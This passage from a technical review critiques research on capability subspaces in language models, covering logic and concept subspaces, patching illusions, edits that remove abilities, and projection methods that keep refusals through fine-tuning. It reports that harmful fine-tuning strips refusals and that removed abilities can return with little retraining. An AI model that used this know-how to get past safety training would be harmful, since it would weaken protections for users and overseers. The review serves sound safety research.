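A steering vector, which is a direction in activation space, also doesn't determine a single direction in weight space. Adding a vector v to a layer's output by changing the layer's weights requires a change ΔW such that ΔW x = v for every input x. The rank-1 change vaᵀ works if a·x = 1 for each input. With 100 linearly independent inputs, this sets 100 conditions on the 4,096 entries of a, leaving a 3,996-dimensional set of solutions. These solutions all have the same effect on those 100 inputs but different effects on others.

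Going from weights to activations is easier than the reverse, because a given weight change shifts the activations for each input in only one way. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko went from weights to activations when they compared a gradient step with a steering vector, so their comparison doesn't show that the weight gradients of many examples share a few directions.

### Two dimensions for a syllogism

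The most direct test of a capability subspace in activations concerns logic. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) asked language models to answer "1" if a short argument was valid and "2" if it was invalid. One argument has the premises "the desk is pink" and "if the desk is cool, then it is pink", and the conclusion "the desk is cool". The right answer is "2", because the premises allow the desk to be pink without being cool.

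They looked for the smallest subspace of a layer's activations that the model needs for these questions. If U is a matrix whose columns form an orthonormal basis of the subspace, and μ is the layer's average activation on unrelated text, they replaced each activation h with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

One experiment kept only the variation inside a subspace defined by U, which was trained so that the restricted model gave nearly the same output probabilities as the intact one. A second experiment deleted the variation inside the subspace and kept everything else.

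A two-dimensional subspace was enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, whose layers have 4,096 dimensions, and a one-dimensional subspace was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. The table shows averages across the two models. Its last two rows show results from testing whether the subspace works for arguments unlike those used to find it.

| Arguments | Intact | Subspace deleted | Only the subspace kept |
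|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 99% | 51% | 99% |
| New phrasing | 97% | 50% | 96% |
| Invented words | 97% | 51% | 96% |

Guessing would score 50%. Deleting the subspace left factual knowledge, memory for word lists and one-digit multiplication about as good as before, while keeping only the subspace reduced performance on all three to chance or below. On these tests, the subspace meets the conditions for sufficiency, necessity and distinctness, at least in activation space. Kean and Boix-Adsera call it "core machinery for logic".

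The subspace may instead encode the model's answer rather than its reasoning. By the middle layers, the model may already have computed whether the argument is valid, and a yes-or-no answer needs only one dimension. Deleting that dimension would reduce accuracy to chance, and keeping only that dimension would preserve accuracy, even if the reasoning in earlier layers used thousands of dimensions. This reading fits the paper's findings that the number of dimensions needed falls with depth and that the chosen layers are close to where a simple linear classifier can first detect whether the argument is valid.

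Kean and Boix-Adsera tested whether the logic subspace merely chooses between the characters "1" and "2". They gave the models the same factual questions with the answers labelled either 1 and 2 or A and B. The models could still answer the numbered questions after the subspace was deleted in the middle layers, which rules out that explanation there. In the last layer they tested in Qwen, the deletion reduced accuracy on the numbered version to 0% and left the lettered version unaffected, so the subspace did control the output characters in that layer. This test doesn't settle whether the subspace represents only "valid" and "invalid". In Gemma, activations projected onto a two-dimensional logic subspace formed clusters that matched the forms of argument, which is some evidence that it represents more than validity.

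The results for other kinds of logic are less clear. On a test of multi-step deduction about invented categories ("All cumps are plints"), keeping only the subspace and deleting it both affected performance. A subspace for logic in general should have been enough for this test. But the intact Qwen answered only 74% of these questions correctly, so the test had little room to show a difference. The factual questions came from 59 sources, three of which test logic. Even if accuracy on those three fell from 80% to 50%, the average over all 59 would fall by only 1.5 points, so a stable average doesn't show whether the deletion lowered accuracy on them.

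Kean and Boix-Adsera don't report results for random subspaces. Deleting two random dimensions out of 4,096 would probably do very little, so that baseline matters less than usual. A subspace trained in the same way on a different two-choice task would be a better comparison. If every such task yielded one or two dimensions, the small number would reflect the format of the answers.

From layer 6 of Qwen onward, one of the model's 4,096 activations accounts for 99.98% of the variance, yet the subspaces that worked in late layers overlapped with it no more than expected by chance. The directions with the most squared length need not be the ones that matter for the task, as is also true of the steepest directions of the loss.

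### A thousand dimensions for naming things

The number of dimensions was very different for a task with more possible answers. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models name everyday objects from their descriptions, such as "raisin" from "dried grape". In Llama-3.1 70B, they looked for directions in which the activations for different concepts kept the same pattern from the middle layers to the late ones. They then shuffled the concepts separately in each layer and kept only the directions that agreed across layers more than the shuffled data did. This left 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions, or 14%.

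Xu and colleagues compared this subspace with random ones of the same size. They ran the model on a prompt with wrong descriptions in its examples, then replaced the part of the activation in the subspace with the same part from a run on the correct prompt. This activation patching recovered up to 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word, and up to 98% when the question itself was wrong. Patching random subspaces recovered much less in both cases.

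Keeping only the conceptual subspace preserved nearly all of the performance in most layers, so the subspace was close to sufficient. Deleting it had the largest effects around layers 44–45 and 77–78, where the log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1, leaving the word with less than 37% of its original probability. Deleting random subspaces had little effect, even with 2,048 dimensions. But performance didn't collapse without the conceptual subspace, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has partly redundant routes to the answer. For deleting a subspace to remove a dangerous ability, the model would have to depend on that subspace more than it did here.

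Patching 2,048 dimensions restored more performance than patching 1,180, and smaller subspaces restored less, so 1,180 isn't a sharp boundary. The method can't find more dimensions than the dataset has concepts, which is 1,854, so a larger vocabulary might raise the count. In Qwen2.5-3B, whose layers are only 2,048 wide, the same procedure kept 1,537 dimensions, or 75%.

The two studies suggest that the size of an activation subspace depends partly on how many answers the task allows. Judging a syllogism takes one or two dimensions, while telling 1,854 things apart takes many more. The methods also differ. Kean and Boix-Adsera searched for the smallest subspace that works, while Xu and colleagues kept every direction that passed a statistical test. Neither study's dimension count measures how much of the model is involved in producing the answer.

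### Gradients with respect to activations

Some researchers use gradients to find activation subspaces, an approach closer to the original hypothesis. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied latent reasoning models, which work through a problem in a series of vectors, or "thoughts", instead of written steps. They trained versions of GPT-2 small separately on graph-hopping, their name for following chains of invented categories, and on school maths problems.

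For each thought, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought vector on many examples, and kept enough singular directions to account for 95% of the gradients' squared length. They then measured the overlap between the subspaces for successive thoughts. Coconut and CODI are two ways of training latent reasoning models. The first row is a control that replaces the changing thoughts with fixed tokens learned in training, and the third is a version of Coconut with a disrupted training schedule.

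| Model | Graph-hopping: directions | Graph-hopping: overlap | Maths: directions | Maths: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | 16 | 0.87 | 142 | 0.71 |
| Coconut | 12 | 0.97 | 127 | 0.51 |
| Coconut, disrupted | 16 | 0.49 | 122 | 0.57 |
| CODI | 33 | 0.90 | 36 | 0.27 |

These subspaces are fairly small compared with GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. For graph-hopping they stayed mostly the same from one thought to the next, but for maths they rotated. The maths subspaces still share some directions, since an overlap of 0.51 between two 127-dimensional subspaces is about three times what chance would give. However, a subspace measured at the first thought would miss much of what matters at the next.

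The most compact and stable subspaces came from graph-hopping, where the thoughts contributed little to accuracy. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from Coconut, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on graph-hopping and from 35.7% to 7.7% on maths. Deleting only the gradient directions also lowered accuracy on maths in every model, while deleting random directions had no effect. On graph-hopping, deleting the gradient directions didn't change accuracy, but amplifying them many times over changed answers in the standard Coconut and the fixed-token model. So a subspace can be small, stable and able to influence the output without being necessary for accuracy.

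The split between the tasks did not carry over to a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B. The standard Coconut model's subspaces were stable on both tasks, with an overlap of 0.93 on maths. CODI's rotated on maths and, at first, on graph-hopping. The number of directions also changed greatly. Graph-hopping needed only one or two, and maths needed about 300 in both versions of Coconut.

The one or two directions may reflect errors more than graph-hopping. The Llama models got at least 99.6% of the graph-hopping questions right, so a few mistakes with long gradients could account for almost all of the squared length. Each model also trained on one task, so differences between the subspaces could come from the training rather than the abilities.

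In Self-Policy Distillation, Hao and colleagues find a gradient subspace from 50 maths problems, using a loss on only the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct, such as the final number. They keep the leading singular directions in a middle layer and the last layer, and use them to filter the model's keys and values while it writes its own practice answers. They then remove the filter and fine-tune the model on those answers.

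With Qwen2.5-0.5B, this raised accuracy from 11% to 23% on GSM8K and from 16% to 32% on SVAMP, another set of maths word problems. The choice of tokens mattered, because GSM8K accuracy rose only to 13% when Hao and colleagues computed the loss on the whole sequence instead.

Whether the gain depends on a special subspace is harder to tell. By default, the method keeps half of all the directions, which is not a small subspace. Hao and colleagues have an appendix section headed "Rank-Matched Random Subspace Controls", but none of the alternatives in it is a random subspace:

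| Directions kept | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 23.0% | 32.3% |
| Bottom half | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| Complement of the top half | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Top half, from shuffled labels | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Original model, no training | 11.0% | 16.0% |

The second and third rows are probably the same control run twice, because when a method keeps half of the directions, the bottom half is the complement of the top half. Their scores are close, and both are well above the original model's, so about half of the improvement came from directions that the method ranks as least relevant to maths. Training on the model's own answers without any projection gave 17.0% on GSM8K and 19.3% on SVAMP, so much of the benefit on GSM8K may come from self-training.

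The top half still did best on both tests. But each test had only 100 questions, so its advantage over the bottom half on GSM8K was six questions. Comparing the top half with several random halves on a larger test would show how much of the advantage comes from the gradient.

The subspace also wasn't consistently selective. Running the method on multiple-choice knowledge questions raised the GSM8K score to 26.7%, more than running it on maths did. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a reasoning signal that transfers between domains. Such transfer is good for training, but it counts against a separate subspace for maths. Running the method on code was more selective, raising the score only to 13.3%. The practice questions changed along with the subspace each time, so these results can't separate their effects.

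### The patching illusion

Patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a mathematical example and with language models on two tasks, including factual recall.

The illusion arises when a subspace combines two directions. One carries information about the feature but has no effect on the output. The other can affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching the subspace uses the information in the first direction to activate the second.

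For example, let the feature s be +1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one. A layer has three activations, which are (s, 0, s) on every normal input, and the model's output is

2 × (second activation) + (third activation)

The output is s, and the model gets it entirely from the third activation. The first has no effect, and the second is always 0.

The direction u = (0.71, 0.71, 0) doesn't involve the third activation. The part of the activation along u is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for a valid argument and (−0.5, −0.5, 0) for an invalid one. Patching the valid part into a run on an invalid argument changes (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output flips from −1 to +1. A researcher could conclude that u represents validity in this model, although the third activation, which the model normally relies on, still has the value for "invalid".

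The direction u also passes the two tests that Kean and Boix-Adsera used. Keeping only the part along u leaves (s/2, s/2, 0), and the output is s, as before. Deleting that part leaves (s/2, −s/2, s), and the output is 0 for both kinds of argument. So u looks both sufficient and necessary, even though it is not close to the pathway the model uses.

The logic subspace isn't necessarily an illusion, but Kean and Boix-Adsera trained it to reproduce the model's output, and in the example u and the third activation meet that objective equally well. They started each search among the directions in which the layer's activations vary most, which makes a dormant direction less likely, though the search could move away from them.

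Gradients have the same problem. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is (0, 2, 1), and 80% of its squared length lies along the second activation, which never changes on normal inputs. Gradients show which directions could change the output, including ones that the model doesn't use on normal inputs. Xu and colleagues' subspace is less prone to this problem because they chose its directions based on how the activations vary across concepts and layers, not on their effect on the output.

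## Whether a capability can be removed or protected by projection

Patching a subspace can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Removing directions from the weights is a stricter test, because they are then missing on every prompt. Researchers have done this to take abilities away, and have also blocked certain directions during fine-tuning to preserve a model's refusals. Some of these interventions work very well on the tests the researchers chose. However, breaking an ability doesn't necessarily show where it was, and the directions that matter for refusals seem to matter for other learning too.

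### An edit that lowers one score

Fu and colleagues tested their hypothesis about low-dimensional capabilities with a method they call SCALPEL. They freeze a model and train rank-2 adapters on its attention and feed-forward matrices. For each training question, which has one right and one wrong answer, the main part of the loss is

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

so training makes the right answer less probable relative to the wrong one. Three penalties limit side effects. Two of them keep the adapters' entries small and mostly near zero. The third applies to ordinary text, where it penalizes whatever the adapters add to the model's activations.

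The researchers edited Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, separately for each of 24 tasks, using 200 to 400 examples per task. To check for damage, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and the average score on about 50 further questions from each task. Before any edit, the perplexity was 11.1 and the average score was 49.7%. The table shows some of the edits.

| Target task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Average score after |
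|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 11.1 | 51.6% |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.2 | 48.0% |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 11.3 | 46.0% |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.4 | 37.9% |
| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 11.1 | 51.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 17.2 | 42.6% |
| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.6 | 41.5% |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.0 | 51.9% |

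Across all 24 edits, average accuracy on the target task fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, while the average score across tasks fell only from 49.7% to 47.2%. Perplexity rose to 13.9, or to 12.3 excluding language generation, the extreme case.

The edits for maths and translation look very selective, but the one for common sense does not. It lowered the average score by 11.8 points. Common sense is only one of the 24 tasks, so even a fall from 100% to zero on it would lower the average by only 4.2 points. The rest of the drop must have come from other tasks. A single task can also get much worse while the average barely changes.

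Fu and colleagues compared SCALPEL with eight methods that rank a model's components by their importance for a task. They added noise to the ten components each method ranked highest, and limited SCALPEL to ten components too. On one task, continuing sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points with almost no side effects. The closest alternative lowered it by 38 points, but left the model with a perplexity of 104 and an average score of 4%.

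This comparison favours SCALPEL because its edit was trained to lower one score and spare the rest, while the noise was untrained. Comparing SCALPEL with another trained edit, such as an adapter confined to random directions, would better test whether its directions are special. The tests are also small, each using a tenth of a task's examples, or 20 to 40 questions. On translation, SCALPEL's lead over the best alternative (20 points against 18) seems to be a difference of one question.

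### Breaking an ability and finding it

If the edits delete abilities, the model should end up guessing and score about 50%, because Fu and colleagues define accuracy on the target task as the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The edited model scored 0% on maths. A model has to tell the two answers apart to consistently rank the wrong one higher, so a model that did this would still have the knowledge. The loss allows this outcome because it keeps falling after the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.

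Another possibility is that both answers became so improbable that the difference between their probabilities vanished. This could explain why, for "sun" in German, the gap between "Sonne" and "Mond" fell from 0.923 to 0.000. It is hard to choose between these explanations because a few of the unedited scores are also far below 50%, including 12.2% for multimodal understanding. The scores for the 24 tasks may therefore follow a different rule from the stated one.

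An edit might ruin the moral reasoning score without affecting any moral knowledge. The examples include "Is it right to help others?" and "Should you keep promises?", with "yes" as the right answer and "no" as the wrong one. If "yes" is right for most questions, the edit would only need to give the model a slight general preference for "no". On one published example, "Should you stand up for justice?", the original model's probability for "yes" was only 0.014 higher than for "no".

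The edit's effect could also depend on the format of the question. The penalty on ordinary text trains the adapters to have no effect there, so they may learn to act only on prompts that look like test questions. Fu and colleagues tested the edits on new questions from the same datasets, but they don't report whether the effect holds in other formats or whether a little retraining would restore the ability. Without those tests, SCALPEL shows that a small edit can lower a score, but not that the model has lost the ability.

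Fu and colleagues take the low rank as evidence that capabilities are low-dimensional, and say a two-dimensional subspace is enough to disable most of them. But an adapter's rank is not the number of dimensions it is trained in, and rank-2 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of this model have about 1.4 million trainable parameters. Higher-rank adapters also tended to do less damage, which they regard as further support. On common sense, accuracy fell by 3 points at rank 1, 21 at rank 2, and 3 at ranks 4 and 8. As with ordinary LoRA, a lack of capacity can't explain why ranks 4 and 8 did less damage. The cause may be the scaling factor α/r. If α stayed at 16, that factor fell from 8 at rank 2 to 2 at rank 8.

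More encouragingly, the method lowered common-sense accuracy by between 10 and 38 points in all six models that Fu and colleagues tried, with little change in the average score. Adapters trained to disable related tasks also had similar weights, with language tasks forming a separate group from reasoning tasks. This would be expected if related abilities shared directions, but the weights might also be similar because related tasks share wording.

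Even an edit that passed every test might not reveal where an ability is located. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found this for factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores the original activations in one part of the model at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, the layer appears to store the fact. They then tried to overwrite facts by editing the weights of different layers. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. Similarly, Fu and colleagues' adapters may be in a convenient place to interrupt an ability rather than in the place where the model carries it out.

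### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues try to protect a behaviour rather than remove it, by keeping fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals. At each training step, they compute one gradient from a batch of the customer's data and another from a single safety example, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the model declines.

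They then take the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive or zero, a step on the customer's data doesn't make the refusal less likely, at least to a first approximation, so they leave the step alone. If it is negative, they reshape each gradient into matrices that match the model's weight matrices. They use SVD to find the k leading output directions of each safety matrix, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and replace the customer's gradient G with

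G − UUᵀG

For example, suppose that a weight matrix has two rows and two columns, and that the two gradients are

```
safety      customer
3  1        −1  2
0  0         4  1
```

The inner product is 3×(−1) + 1×2 = −1, so the gradients conflict. The safety gradient has only one output direction, (1, 0), so the projection deletes the whole first row of the customer's gradient. Subtracting only the part of the customer's gradient along the safety gradient would be a smaller correction that also removes the conflict. It changes the first row to (−0.7, 2.1), which makes the inner product zero.

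Projecting out k output directions blocks more than k dimensions, because the layer can no longer change its output along those directions for any input. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, projecting out ten directions blocks 40,960 dimensions, which leaves more than 99% of the matrix's gradient space for other learning.

The method worked very well in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The table shows how often two models complied with harmful requests before and after five passes through each dataset.

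| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful answers | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B, school maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% |

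The protection barely reduced accuracy. Llama scored 84.7% on GSM8K with the projection and 84.9% without it, and 98.0% and 98.3% on database queries. Ten directions per matrix were enough to protect refusals. With 100 or 1,000, maths accuracy dropped noticeably, so the extra directions included some that the model needed to learn maths. Refusals also survived much longer fine-tuning and most prompts worded to get round them. The strongest such attack still succeeded on Mistral 34% of the time, compared with 97% before fine-tuning.

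Mistral refused far more harmful requests after learning maths than it did originally, which is odd because projection can only remove part of an update and so can't by itself teach a model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the steps where the two gradients agreed, which they had left unchanged. Removing the harmful part of some steps while keeping the helpful part of others would gradually push a model toward refusing. If so, the method strengthens refusal as well as protecting it, and it would be useful to test whether the model also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

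These results support a practical version of the claim that a few directions matter for refusals, in which researchers remeasure the directions at every step where the gradients conflict. They are less informative about whether these directions are distinct from those used in ordinary learning. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients for maths and code mostly pointed against the safety gradient, so ordinary learning does enter what they call the safety subspace, although it didn't need to.

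### Why the safety gradient looks compact

Zhang and colleagues argue that the method works because safety gradients have an unusually low rank. They measured the share of a gradient's squared length in its leading singular directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were:

| Directions kept | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| 20 | 92% | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 77% | 70% |
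| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 80% |

In Mistral and Qwen models, ten directions held 88% and 90% of the safety gradient, and 32% to 48% of the gradients for maths and code.

The last two columns count against the view that every capability is low-dimensional. For maths and code in Llama, even 1,000 directions hold less than 90% of the squared length. Ten directions still hold far more than the 0.24% they would hold if the singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient were all equal, but the paper presents refusal as an exception and describes the gradients for maths and code as high-dimensional. However, these figures describe the rank of gradient matrices, not the number of dimensions that many maths problems share.

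The safety gradient may look compact because refusals are short. The rank of a weight matrix's gradient can't exceed the number of tokens in the text. The safety example has two short sentences, while a solution to a maths problem usually has several longer ones.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, makes this explanation more plausible. It describes its safety gradient as coming from a single example, and for the three models that appear in both papers, it reports shares at 10, 20 and 100 directions identical to those in the first paper. The safety column above may therefore describe one brief refusal, while the other columns describe much more text.

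However, the reported numbers don't quite match that description. A short exchange has a few dozen tokens, so 100 directions should capture all of its gradient. The papers report 95% to 98%, and one model needs more than 1,000 directions to reach 99%. Either the gradient came from more text than a single refusal, or the calculation differs from the one described.

Short answers can't be the whole explanation either. The answers in the code dataset are database queries, many no longer than a refusal, yet their gradients were the least concentrated in Llama. The important difference may be variety. Database queries name different tables and columns, while nearly all the refusals in *Safety at One Shot* begin with "I cannot" or "I can't" and end with bland advice. Repetitive text produces similar activations and errors, so its gradients are concentrated. To separate the effect of refusal from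 that of repetition, one could measure the gradients of equally short and repetitive answers that aren't refusals, such as "Sure, I can help you. Here is some general advice."

The same problem affects the evidence that one refusal can replace many. *Safety at One Shot* reports an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 between the subspace from a single general refusal and the subspace from a batch of refusals. This is impressive if both subspaces have ten dimensions, but if the batch's subspace has 3,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.73. A high overlap could also come from the opening words that the refusals share.

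Some behavioural evidence suggests that different refusals have a lot in common. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 95.2% of harmful requests. Further training on a single refusal of a general request, such as "How can I cause damage?", reduced compliance to 0.3% or less. Training instead on a single refusal to write malware reduced it only to 16.4%, and training on a single refusal to give personal financial advice reduced it only to 15.2%. So most of the effect carried over from one kind of request to another, but some did not.

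A general tendency to refuse may carry over, rather than an ability to recognize harm. In a further experiment, the researchers changed the weights along only the 20 leading singular directions of a refusal's gradient. At the right strength, this change restored the model's refusals. When they increased the strength by more than about 20%, the model began refusing harmless requests, and its performance on ordinary tasks fell quickly.

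### Safety directions in finished weight changes

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied two Llama and three Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They analyzed the total weight change, rather than gradients, between a base model and its "aligned" version, which the developer has trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They applied SVD to the change in each weight matrix and treated the leading output directions as the candidate safety subspace. They repeated the analysis with models they had fine-tuned on safe answers only.

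Their first experiment tested whether this subspace is more closely related to harmful training than to useful training. They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay in the subspace. Two controls replaced the subspace's directions with ones drawn at random from all the singular directions of the alignment change, or with the leading directions of a random matrix.

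The candidate subspace held no more of the squared length of either weight change than the random subspaces did, but it had a larger effect on behaviour. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. For maths, the effect is the gain on GSM8K. For harmful answers, it is the increase in harmfulness, scored from 1 to 5. "Random" refers to the first control.

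| Model | Maths, leading directions | Maths, random | Harm, leading directions | Harm, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful changes alike, and are therefore directions of general learning. The results for the two smallest models fit this well. In the other three, the leading directions had a clearer advantage over random ones for harm than for maths. The maths results for these three are noisy, because the models gained only 7 to 11 points on GSM8K from full fine-tuning, so a one-point difference changes the percentage a lot. Still, the table is consistent with some connection between the directions and safety,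 even though it rules out a clean separation.

In the second experiment, the researchers mixed harmful answers into the maths data, making them a fifth of the total, and removed the candidate subspace from the resulting weight change. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness would have fallen faster if the subspace had contained mainly the harmful part of the change. Removing the leading directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell by about the same amount in both cases.

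In their third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace anywhere in the weights, not just among the leading directions of alignment. Alignment training increases refusals and harmful training reduces them, so if refusals had their own subspace, both weight changes should contain it. They measured the overlap between the weight changes from training on alignment, harmful answers and maths. All three pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but in no layer of any model was the overlap between alignment and harmful training the largest. The largest was often between maths and harmful training.

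This is good evidence that fine-tuning runs share directions whatever the training task, but weaker evidence that no directions are specific to refusal. The maths and harmful runs started from the same model and used the same training settings, which could make their weight changes alike. Alignment also trains a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which may account for most of the weight change.

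The researchers did their own safety training to solve this last problem, but it didn't make the models very safe. On the harmfulness scale, where 1 is best, the base version of Llama-2 7B scored 4.27, the version they fine-tuned on safe answers scored 3.54, and the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. Their fine-tuning barely taught the model to refuse, so the resulting weight change is not a good place to look for the directions of refusal.

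In the fourth experiment, the researchers ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful prompts, and measured how far the leading activation directions overlapped. The two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths problems. But overlap is a poor way to detect a single important direction. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 directions have an overlap of 0.99, even if the direction they don't share controls refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing one direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing.

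### How far the two results conflict

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that maths overlaps with the directions associated with safety. Zhang and colleagues found that the maths gradient often opposes the safety gradient, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that updates along the leading alignment directions also improve maths. They disagree over whether those directions can be blocked without losing the new skill.

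The results probably differ partly because the two papers blocked directions at different times. The earlier model predicts (w₁ + w₂)x and should predict x. Starting from zero, ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5, so deleting the change in w₁ afterwards leaves a prediction of 0.5x. But if w₁ stays fixed at zero throughout training, w₂ rises to 1 and the model learns the task perfectly. Zhang and colleagues projected during training, so the model could still learn through other directions. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from a finished change, when the remaining directions could no longer adjust to compensate.

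The two studies also used different subspaces. Zhang and colleagues blocked ten directions per matrix and recomputed them whenever the gradients conflicted. Ponkshe and colleagues kept their subspace fixed, and their smallest had 1% of the possible directions, or about 40 in a matrix with 4,096. In Llama-2 7B, keeping only the part of the change in those directions raised harmfulness from 1.74 to 1.81, whereas the full change raised it to 3.41. So the effect of harmful training was not concentrated in a few leading alignment directions, but it could still depend on a few directions that shift from step to step.

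Zhang and colleagues also considered which way a step moves along a direction, which a subspace doesn't specify. Moving one way may weaken refusals, while moving the other way strengthens them. They blocked a step only when it pointed the wrong way, whereas a fixed projection treats both ways the same.

Two earlier studies that Ponkshe and colleagues cite suggest that remeasuring is important. Both found specific weights that the original model's safety depended on, but freezing those weights during fine-tuning did not keep the model safe, because fine-tuning could still undo its refusals by changing other weights.

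Projection during training can also work in activation space. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues looked for activation directions that represent an unwanted concept and removed them from the activations while fine-tuning the model. They then ran the model without the projection. One test used models that start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. The method made such answers about ten times rarer without harming performance on the training task.

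This is closely related to Zhang and colleagues' method. If the projection removes UUᵀh from an activation h, the error vector that passes back through it also loses its part along U. For a weight matrix that writes directly into h, the gradient therefore becomes G − UUᵀG, the same formula as before. The weights receive no signal to write along the blocked directions, so the model has to learn the task in some other way. That both methods succeed is evidence that fine-tuning can often produce the same skill in several ways. This redundancy makes it easier to protect a behaviour during training, but harder to remove an ability permanently.

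### How removed abilities return

If an engineer deletes the part of a weight change that lies in a k-dimensional subspace, the edited model differs from the original by just k numbers. Anyone who wants the ability back needs to recover only those numbers, or any others with the same effect. Similarly, a rank-2 adapter can exactly cancel a rank-2 edit. This is a basic weakness of removing only a few directions, and it gets worse as researchers find smaller subspaces for an ability, because the edited model then stays closer to one that has it.

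A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can return quickly after it seems to have been deleted. In *Safety at One Shot*, training on 100 harmful answers made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 95.5% of harmful requests, and ten passes over one refusal then reduced compliance to 0%. The same repair reduced compliance from 98.5% to 16.4% in Mistral and from 98.8% to 10.0% in Qwen, both lower than before the harmful training. It worked just as well after training on 1,000 harmful answers, and it took about as many steps in a 70-billion-parameter model as in one with 7 billion.

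One example with two short sentences can't teach a model which requests are harmful. The model must have kept that knowledge while complying with them, and needed only a little training to use it again. This helps developers repair a model. But abilities that developers try to suppress also seem to remain in the model and return with little training, as Siddiqui and colleagues argue, which helps attackers.

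If an edited model recovers an ability after far less training than a similar model needs to learn it for the first time, much of the ability was probably still there after the edit. Recovery alone doesn't prove that the edit left the ability intact, since enough training can teach it from scratch.

### Building the separation into training

A different approach is to make a model store certain knowledge in a chosen place from the start. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some of the model's parameters before training for knowledge they may later want to remove. When a training example contains that knowledge, they set the gradient to zero for all other parameters, so the example can change only the reserved ones. After training, they delete the reserved parameters.

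They tested this by removing one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Filtering unwanted text out of the training data usually misses some of it because of labelling mistakes. When there were such mistakes, their method offered a better balance than filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest. Recovering the removed knowledge also took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in an already trained model.

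This is some of the best evidence that necessity and distinctness can hold in a language model, at least approximately. But it doesn't support the claim that capabilities are low-dimensional, because the subspace has one dimension for each reserved parameter and can be very large. A large subspace may even be an advantage, because deleting more of what the model learned leaves more for an attacker to rebuild.

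An ordinary model might keep biology in a separate subspace that nobody has found because each of its directions combines millions of parameters. So even if researchers have to force knowledge into a separate place, it doesn't follow that ordinary training mixes everything together. Shilov and colleagues, whose main aim was to cope with badly labelled data, avoid having to search for such a subspace by deciding in advance where the knowledge will go. Their results show that a model can perform reasonably well with its knowledge separated in this way, but not whether a model would separate it without being made to. Their models were also much smaller than those people usually worry about.

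## Experiments that would settle the question

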